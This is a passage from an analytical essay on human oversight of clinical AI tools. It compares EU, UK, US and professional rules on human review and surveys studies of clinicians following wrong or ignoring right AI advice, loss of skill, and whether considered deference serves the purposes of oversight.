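
According to Taylor Wessing, manufacturers of medical devices have to satisfy the AI Act as well as the device rules, because the final compromise rejected a European Parliament proposal to move these devices to the part of the Act where only a few of its provisions apply directly. The compromise moved only machinery. But the amendment lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

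A revision of the device rules themselves could go further. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making those rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, an article on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

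The revision has not changed anything yet, so Articles 14 and 26 are still due to apply to medical devices in August 2028. By then, a different law with different wording may require human oversight instead.

### European data protection law asks who really decided

Dr Costa's hospital already has to obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when a law authorises the decision or the person explicitly consents. They are narrower for health data, where the organisation needs safeguards for the person and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

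Article 22 applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated, but a human signature alone doesn't take a decision outside it, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018. An organisation can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies automatic outputs without influencing the result doesn't count. The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

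The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule further in December 2023, in a case about credit scores (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and some general information but kept the details of the calculation secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

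The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

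Mary, the patient whose doctor could not explain the network's estimate of her cancer risk, is in a similar position, because the company that made the network can say the estimate is only advice. If SCHUFA applies to her case, the estimate itself could count as the decision, even though a doctor signed the treatment plan. Mary could then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, express her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

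SCHUFA may not apply to medicine, because the Court's ruling was about credit agencies and contracts. Doctors also usually need a patient's consent before treatment, so one could argue that the patient makes the final decision. This argument is weaker when the software's answer leads a doctor to offer nothing. A patient who isn't offered a biopsy because of a low score can't accept or refuse one. The authorities' guidelines give decisions that affect access to health services as an example of a significant effect.

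Article 22 may also change, because the Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of another package of amendments.

### The UK requires "meaningful human involvement"

British statute now includes the idea behind those guidelines. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

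The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, including her health. A sepsis score is an example of profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator had already said in its AI guidance that, for involvement to be meaningful, a reviewer should actively weigh up the recommendation, consider additional factors and have the authority to go against it.

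Parliament relaxed the general rules on automated decisions but kept tighter ones for sensitive data such as health records. If a significant decision relies even partly on health data, an organisation can't leave it to software without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. A hospital that claims to have a human in the loop therefore risks serious consequences if that person's involvement isn't meaningful.

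### US federal law requires software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation, under conditions set out in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images or certain signals can't qualify, which rules out Dr Costa's thyroid tool. To qualify, software must display or analyse medical information, and support or give recommendations to a health professional.

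To be exempt, the software must also enable the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely *primarily* on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. This condition applies to the software and its intended use, so a program that clearly displays its sources and reasoning can keep its exemption even if a particular doctor never reads them. If a program doesn't display them clearly, its maker has to meet the rules for devices, but the doctor may still use it once it is lawfully on the market.

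In the September 2022 version of its guidance on how it interprets these conditions, the FDA warned of automation bias, saying that people are more likely to over-rely on software when it gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when they have little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore treated software as outside the exemption if it produced one specific diagnosis or instruction, or supported an urgent decision. To make independent review possible, it recommended that makers describe in plain language the intended patients, the data used, the logic of the algorithm and the results of any clinical studies.

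In January 2026 the FDA replaced that version with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The head of the FDA presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain and that there was no fundamental deregulation. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes the most important change, which is that the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends only one diagnosis or treatment. The guidance's examples are cases where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

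The FDA no longer considers automation bias or the urgency of a decision when it asks whether software merely supports a professional. Both remain relevant to whether she can review the software's recommendation independently, which she may not have time to do in an emergency. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate action would therefore still be a device. Two legal accounts of this change seem to conflict but can both be right, because they describe different conditions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, while AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about the bias and still regulates software for urgent decisions as a device.

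In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the FDA made revisions of this size without asking for public comment. They also note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the agency promoted it as a way to encourage AI innovation. The guidance therefore offers little direct help with language models such as the one behind AI Consult, which can give plausible reasons that may not be what produced the suggestion.

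### Some states regulate how a doctor refuses payment

In the United States, state health insurance laws set some of the most explicit requirements for the human's own reasoning. Insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, and many use software to help.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's own clinician and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

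Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the vendor CureIS Healthcare, summarises the requirements of Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026. Before an insurer refuses a claim or an advance approval as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

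Both laws require the doctor to do something in each case, so an insurer cannot comply merely by employing a qualified doctor and giving her an override button. California lists the information she must consider, and Arizona requires her to make her own judgement. Still, the word "solely" leaves room for evasion. A director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at one page of the patient's record could claim to have relied on both.

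The laws also restrict denials but not approvals, which makes sense if the main danger is an insurer saving money by refusing care. Oddly, though, a medical director who has never met the patient must exercise independent judgement before refusing to pay for a biopsy, while neither law requires this of the doctor who recommended it.

### The medical profession asks for more, but cannot enforce it directly

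The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a revised statement on AI in medical care in October 2025. It treats AI as an aid to physicians, who keep final responsibility for decisions about their patients. The association's International Code of Medical Ethics, revised in 2022, also requires physicians to take responsibility for their medical decisions. They must not change a sound medical judgement because of instructions that conflict with medical considerations.

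Unlike most of the laws, these norms apply to the doctor herself. They would forbid Dr Costa to treat the software's output as a substitute for her responsibility, and they would support a doctor whose manager told her to stop overriding it. But the association can't fine anyone or take away a licence. Its norms have practical force only where national associations, licensing bodies or courts adopt similar ones.

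### Which rules does Dr Costa's hospital break?

Suppose Dr Costa's hospital could be in any of these places, and that all the postponed duties already applied.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What satisfies it | Approving every output in four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Software company | A design that lets a competent person understand, override and stop the system | No breach, unless the design makes effective oversight impossible |
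| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Breach only if her workload shows a lack of support, or the hospital ignores the instructions for use |
| GDPR, Article 22, read with SCHUFA | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision | A person with real influence on the outcome, or else explicit consent or a suitable law, with safeguards | Probable breach if the hospital has no such consent or law |
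| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whoever is responsible for the decision | Meaningful human involvement, or else explicit consent or a specific legal basis, with safeguards | Probable breach if the hospital has neither |
| US section 520(o)(1)(E) | Software company that wants the exemption | Software whose basis a clinician can review independently | No breach, because the condition concerns the software |
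| California SB 1120 | Insurer | A licensed professional who considers the request, the history and the patient's circumstances | Does not apply to treatment; breach if she denied care this way for an insurer |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer | A medical director who reviews each denial and judges it independently | Does not apply to treatment; breach if she denied claims this way |
| World Medical Association norms | Physician | Taking responsibility for her own medical decisions | Contrary to the norms, with no direct legal penalty |

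The AI Act is the law that deals most explicitly with human oversight, but it may not apply to Dr Costa's approvals. She has the competence and authority that Article 26 requires. Her hospital would be more likely to be in breach if the provider's instructions told doctors to examine each image before reading the output, because Article 26 requires the hospital to take measures to ensure that it uses the system as instructed. The provider might also be at fault if its software let doctors approve a whole day's scans with one button. Article 14 covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and a doctor could hardly oversee 200 outputs effectively with one click.

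Data protection law is more likely to apply to Dr Costa, even though lawmakers didn't write it for medicine. Under both the European guidelines and the British statute, her signature counts for little if she has no influence on the result. A patient would still have to show that the decision affected them significantly. In the EU, the patient would also have to persuade a court either to apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to a hospital or to find that Dr Costa's involvement was only token.

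She would also need evidence. Four seconds is suspicious but not conclusive, because an experienced endocrinologist may recognise an obvious cyst almost immediately. Knight describes insurers' systems that store a reviewer's name and a timestamp when the reviewer approves a batch of recommendations, and a hospital's record could contain just as little.

A long run of approvals is better evidence than a single quick one. Suppose the software gets 5% of its readings wrong and Dr Costa has approved 2,000 in a row. About 100 of those readings were probably wrong. If she caught and rejected even one error in ten, the chance of her missing all 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A hospital could run this check with its logs and a reasonable estimate of the software's error rate, but none of the rules above expressly requires it to.

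The rules are harder to apply to Dr Brandt, who orders the biopsy against her own judgement to avoid defending an override in court. Her hospital can show that a competent person examined the case and had the power to disagree, which would normally satisfy the AI Act. Under SCHUFA, she arguably still drew strongly on the flag, because it determined what she did even though she didn't believe it. An Arizona medical director who denied claims in this way would have formed an independent judgement and then ignored it, which hardly seems to be what the legislature intended.

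Rules about approving outputs also work poorly for mistakes of omission. When a sepsis score stays low and the night doctor doesn't go to the bedside, he has no recommendation to sign. The AI Act's duties to understand and monitor the system still apply, but there is no particular decision to review.

SCHUFA also creates a problem for hospitals that want doctors to follow software more often. If a hospital makes overrides so inconvenient that doctors almost never attempt one, its compliance rate will rise, but a court will also be more likely to treat the software's output as the decision. The hospital could argue that its doctors agree with the software because it is usually right, but it would need to show that they reject the output when it is wrong.

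## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a machine?

A hospital can show that its doctors reject wrong outputs only if someone knows which outputs were wrong. In ordinary practice, this can take months to emerge, and for some patients it never does. Researchers therefore tend to use cases with a known answer, mix wrong advice with correct advice, and record how clinicians respond to each. In most of these experiments, clinicians follow wrong advice often enough to make their review an unreliable safeguard. They also reject a lot of correct advice, and in at least one study they lost more correct answers this way than by following wrong advice.

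### How researchers measure deference

Suppose a hospital tests an endocrinologist on 200 old thyroid scans whose true diagnoses it now knows. For each scan, she records her own judgement, sees the software's answer, and then gives a final answer.

| Her first judgement | Software's answer | Scans | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
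| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her final answer matches the software's on 178 scans, or 89%. But on 130 of those, she had reached the same answer before she saw the software's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first judgement and the advice agree. Two rates describe what she did on the other 70 scans, where she and the software initially disagreed.

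The first is how often she switched to right advice after a wrong first judgement, 30 times out of 40, or 75%. The second is how often she kept a right first judgement against wrong advice, 12 times out of 30, or 40%. If her reliance were perfectly appropriate, both rates would be 100%. The two rates have to be read together, because a doctor who copied every answer would switch 100% of the time and keep 0%, and a doctor who never looked at the software would do the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and this endocrinologist does some of both.

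Her accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, which would probably satisfy the hospital. But for 18 patients, the software leads her to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the overall figure doesn't show this.

Studies commonly ask doctors for an answer before and after they see the machine's advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), for example, did this with 50 physicians and advice from GPT-4. This design has two drawbacks. Doctors may correct some mistakes just because they get a second look. They may also defend an answer they have already given more strongly than they would at work, where the software's answer is often on the screen from the start.

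The alternative is to compare doctors who see the advice with a control group who don't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains how to use the difference between the groups to estimate how often doctors accept the advice. This design is closer to how clinics use the software, but it can't show which doctors changed their minds.

A control group can make a large difference to the result. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong and the doctor could see it, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. This looks like a high rate of deference. But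 when the assistant was wrong and its suggestion was hidden, the doctors still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40%. They made the same mistake without help, presumably because the case was misleading. Showing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance. (One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.)

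These measures also don't record why a clinician changed their answer. Dr Adeyemi, who looked again and noticed an irregular edge, and Dr Costa, who stopped looking, would both count as having taken the software's advice.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

In 2021, Gaube and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with right or wrong diagnostic advice, and told them it came from either an AI system or a human radiologist. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) reports that wrong advice misled physicians at every level of expertise, but cautions that the experiment doesn't establish an effect specific to AI, since people also follow bad advice from colleagues.

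Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

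These drops are very large, but according to the review they shouldn't be applied directly to practice, because the product was simulated. Its 30% error rate is also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, but if a system were wrong only once in a hundred scans, they might stop checking its advice altogether.

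Later work has tested whether training helps and whether doctors can still be misled by advice they are free to ignore. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Some recommendations would contain deliberate errors, which had to be ones that a trained doctor could spot. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases. Half got sound recommendations throughout, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

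Physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The gap in the accuracy of their leading diagnoses was larger, at about 18 points. These averages probably understate the effect of reading an error, because only half of the cases in the second group contained errors, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

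The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that right advice gave. It doesn't show how either group would have done with no advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved without any, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. At least some of the harm therefore comes from the advice itself. Because every participant in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, the trial shows that this amount wasn't enough, but not whether training helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, found that cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

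*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates of appropriate reliance for physicians. The study tested 46 physicians from 21 countries with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then read CORA's answer and sources and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

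Physicians switched in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where they were wrong and CORA was right. When they were right and CORA was wrong, the wrong advice led them to abandon their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%). That is much better than copying every answer, but it would be a poor record for a safety check.

The second rate is imprecise because it is based on only 48 decisions, with a confidence interval of 51% to 78%. There was also no control group, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from having a second look.

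The physicians who gave up right answers weren't necessarily careless. The study required them to read CORA's sources and judge whether each one supported its answer, which is the kind of checking that oversight rules are meant to encourage. In 23 of the 48 cases they thought at least one source did, and in 15 of those 23 the checking misled them into replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Trust in AI may not predict who follows wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability. They also judged the drug to be more effective for those patients. The second result is worrying because doctors are supposed to learn from experience which tools to trust. If the drug works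 and one group gets more of it, more of that group will recover, and the wrong classification will seem correct.

Advice can also influence a doctor who doesn't follow it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians chose a combination of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians with AI advice chose a plan the AI had named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for clinicians without it. When the advice was poor, those who saw it chose a plan one step away from a named one in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided clinicians, although this difference could be due to chance. Moving only partway toward the advice helped preserve the quality of their decisions. A hospital that counted compliance would record these partial moves as overrides, even if the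 advice had shaped them.

Almost all of this research concerns wrong suggestions. Much less of it covers what clinicians miss when the software gives no warning, as in the case of the night-shift doctor whose patient had a low sepsis score. These misses are harder to study in an experiment because the clinician has no suggestion to accept or reject.

### When clinicians ignore right advice

If the physicians in the Chanda study had copied CORA, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. With CORA's help, they were right in 608, or 82.6%. They corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the cases where it was right. In the earlier test for whether review reduces errors, *c* was therefore about 34% and *s* about 10%. With CORA's error rate of 12.5%, this means review led to 36 more errors than copying CORA would have.

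Most of this loss came from under-reliance. Physicians who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's right one 61 times. Physicians who started with a right answer gave it up 17 times when CORA was wrong, and a search for automation bias alone would have found only these 17 cases.

The test favored the software, though. The questions were multiple choice and included all the relevant facts, and Chanda and colleagues used only those for which CORA had found enough evidence to answer. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient's skin and ask how long the rash has been there, but the doctors in this test, like CORA, had only a paragraph to read.

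The best-known result of this kind comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). Parsons and Rodman, the two physicians who want clinicians to stay accountable for treatment, co-wrote it. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

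The trial doesn't establish whether the physicians saw the right answer and ignored it. They could question the model as they liked, so some may have asked it very little, or asked about a detail and never got the diagnosis it would have given for the whole case. Neither rate of appropriate reliance can be calculated without knowing what advice each physician saw. A notice in BMJ Digital Health & AI, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), adds that many participants in studies like this had never used an advanced language model. It treats the results as a challenge to the "fundamental theorem of informatics", which holds that a person with a computer will do better than either alone, but accepts that such tests cover only part of what doctors do.

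The theorem sometimes holds, as it did in the Spanish simulation. After adjustment, one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Doctors who used the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone.

Overrides are particularly hard to interpret when the software is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a model with 75% accuracy and overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart, but only slightly. Because right advice was three times as common, about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes. If the model were right 95% of the time and the rejection rates stayed the same, about 93% of overrides would be mistakes. A hospital manager who saw that figure would probably, and reasonably,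 want fewer overrides, but a general push towards compliance would also remove the overrides that protect patients from the 5% of advice that is wrong.

Clinicians in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult seem to have underused sound advice, which suggests that under-reliance also occurs outside artificial test cases.

### Does expertise protect?

Expertise seems to give some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. In the mammography study, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. They still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, compared with under 20% when the suggestion was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. It adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify,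 which may partly explain the difference, since experts can check more things quickly.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at whether expertise also affects the use of correct advice. Their software, ADIS, reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviour that fits the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one participants, about half of whom had finished their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the software's help, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

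| Participants | Right decisions when ADIS was right | Right decisions when ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but also leads experts to ignore some valid advice. This is plausible, and the difference in pattern between the two groups was statistically significant, but the numbers are tiny. If one trainee had decided differently, 0% would have been 25%. Only two of the eight children's cases came with wrong advice, so the result could reflect something odd about those two. The study also didn't record participants' judgements before they saw the advice, so it can't show who changed their mind.

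In one of the two cases, the researchers had mistakenly left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. ADIS suggested that he didn't, and only two of the six participants who used it made the right decision. But only three of the six without ADIS did, so the software can't be the only reason people seem to have missed or discounted the sentence.

Participants were about as confident when ADIS was wrong as when it was right. Other research finds that people are bad at noticing when AI has misled them. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a 2023 crossover study in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall but misled some at every level of expertise. Nearly half of the errors they made with AI were associated with its misleading effect, yet in interviews all of them denied having been misled. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without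 AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups could tell that the AI had influenced them, rating it as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, but they couldn't tell whether it had helped.

This matters for any rule that relies on doctors to report when they have followed wrong advice from software, because a doctor who has done so may sincerely say she never has.

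Correct advice may mainly benefit weaker doctors. In the Spanish simulation, the quarter of doctors who were least accurate without the assistant gained about 35 percentage points from using it, while the top quarter had no measurable gain. The assistant also helped most with the hardest cases and seemed to do slight harm in the easiest ones. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat these results only as hypotheses. They ranked doctors and cases by performance without the assistant, so a doctor who was just unlucky in those consultations would land in the bottom group and then appear to improve with help.

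If this pattern is real, a single rule for all clinicians is hard to defend. A junior doctor in a village clinic might do better by following the software most of the time, while a specialist using the same tool has more to contribute by disagreeing with it. But the junior doctor is also least likely to notice when the software is wrong. Hospitals most need to know whether experts keep more of their correct judgements without also rejecting more correct advice. Finding out requires measuring both rates of appropriate reliance at each level of experience, using far more decisions with wrong advice than the ten in the autism study.

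### Routine use and loss of skill

Experiments last an hour or two, and the clinicians in them know they are being tested. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot called PreA helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. If doctors had been copying PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A statistical classifier barely did better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either.

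This result is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. It can't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, because the comparison didn't separate correct output from incorrect output. The result would also be the same if the doctors had ignored useful output.

Clinicians who routinely use AI may get worse at diagnosing without it, and then be less able to check its advice. A short experiment can't detect this. The main clinical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that doctors found adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterward. *Doctors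 Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) stresses that these doctors were experienced.

The rate at which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Van Zyl describes this as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but the drop was in percentage points, and the rate doesn't measure accuracy because nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find.

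The study was observational, comparing two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or go without it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier. The colonoscopies still done without AI after a clinic adopts it may also differ from the rest. It would be safer to call the study a warning that needs a randomised test, although Van Zyl calls it the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can lower unaided performance. The study also doesn't show whether doctors regain the skill after a few weeks without AI.

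Even if the decline is real, patients may not have done worse overall, because colonoscopies with AI may have found more adenomas than before. The decline matters when the software is unavailable and when the doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes. The study measured only how doctors performed without the software. Finding a growth unaided is a different task from noticing that software has missed one, though both probably draw on much of the same skill.

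A modest loss of skill could remove most of the benefit of human review. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the clinician's review cut the software's errors from 100 to 67. Suppose that after a few years of routine use she corrects 45% of the errors instead of 60%, and wrongly changes 4% of the right answers instead of 3%. She now removes 45 errors and adds 36, which leaves 91. Her review reduces the total by 9 errors instead of 33, but the hospital's compliance figures would hardly change.

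Trainees could be worse off than experienced doctors, because they may never learn to diagnose without AI. Van Zyl worries about interns who take their diagnoses from AI without examining the patient thoroughly. Little direct evidence exists yet, and collecting it would take years. But hospitals that rely on today's specialists to catch the software's errors will eventually have to replace those specialists with doctors who trained with the software.

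## Can a clinician defer to the machine and still do what the requirement is for?

Dr Costa, who approves each thyroid scan within about four seconds, can catch very few of the software's errors. If catching errors were the only reason to have her there, the hospital could let the software decide alone with little effect on its patients. But people also want a human decision so that someone can answer for it, or so that the treatment fits what the patient wants. A doctor who defers to the software may still be able to do those things, depending partly on how she defers.

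### The argument that deference defeats the requirement

1. Law or professional ethics requires a human decision for some reason, R.
2. The requirement serves R only if the human performs a certain task, T.
3. A clinician who reliably defers to the machine does not perform T.
4. So where clinicians reliably defer, a hospital meets the requirement in form and defeats its purpose.

Two recent papers come close to this argument. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint can keep a process compliant on paper while the algorithm keeps nearly all its influence. *Beyond Automation* argues that the machine may still lead a process that formally has a human in the loop, if clinicians lack the time, authority and information to challenge it.

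In the third premise, "reliably" describes a doctor who would have given the machine's answer whatever it was. Anyone who knows the output already knows her decision, so her signature adds nothing. A doctor who defers on one hard scan at the end of a long clinic is still doing her job, and the premise doesn't apply to her.

If R is safety, the third premise is true almost by definition. A clinician who adopts every output corrects none of the software's errors and adds none of her own, so her patients get exactly the software's accuracy. The premise is less certain if R is one of the other reasons, because a clinician can defer with or without thought.

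### Considered deference

Dr Dahl, another endocrinologist, defers on purpose. She has read her hospital's evaluation of the thyroid software, which found that it classifies nodules more accurately than she does. Before accepting an output, she examines the patient, checks that the image is clear, and considers whether the patient is similar to those in the evaluation. If nothing seems wrong, she accepts the software's answer, even when she would have classified the nodule differently. This is deference because she sets aside her own judgement of the nodule, but she uses her judgement to decide when to defer.

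Some clinicians already decide case by case when to consult an AI. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study about detecting melanoma, a few highly experienced clinicians said they asked AI for a second opinion when they were still unsure after their own assessment. They disagreed about how valuable its opinion was. One GP likened it to "swarm intelligence", while others thought it less authoritative than a colleague. These clinicians could weigh the AI's answer against their own, so they weren't necessarily deferring to it. But unlike Dr Costa, they had thought about when its opinion was worth considering.

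Dr Dahl does fairly well on answerability. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to a tool that has no capacity for ethical judgement. If that is right, Dr Dahl and Dr Costa both stay accountable however much they defer, but they may not both be able to give reasons. If a patient asks why her doctor treated a harmless cyst as a likely cancer, Dr Costa can only say that the software flagged it. Dr Dahl can say how often the software is right about such nodules, as a hospital director could, but she can also say that she examined the patient and found nothing to make this patient an exception.

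One might object that Dr Dahl's reasons are mostly about the software and hardly at all about the nodule. A surgeon who operates based on a pathologist's report also relies on someone else's judgement, but she can ask the pathologist about the slide. A clinician who defers to an opaque network, even after careful thought, cannot question it in this way, and that matters more as the stakes rise.

Considered deference is worse at accounting for the patient's values. Dr Dahl has good evidence that the software predicts well, but if it also recommends treatments, she has no such evidence that it ranks the outcomes as this patient would. An evaluation of accuracy couldn't provide any. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* distinguishes three responsibilities that a clinician bears and an AI cannot: epistemic, relational and "phronetic" (concerning practical wisdom). Dr Dahl's checks may fulfil the first,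 but she doesn't learn from them what this patient hopes for or what it would be wise to do about it.

A clinician could defer to the software on factual questions alone, by accepting its estimate of how likely each outcome is and asking the patient which outcome he would prefer. This works only if the software displays the probabilities as well as its recommendation.

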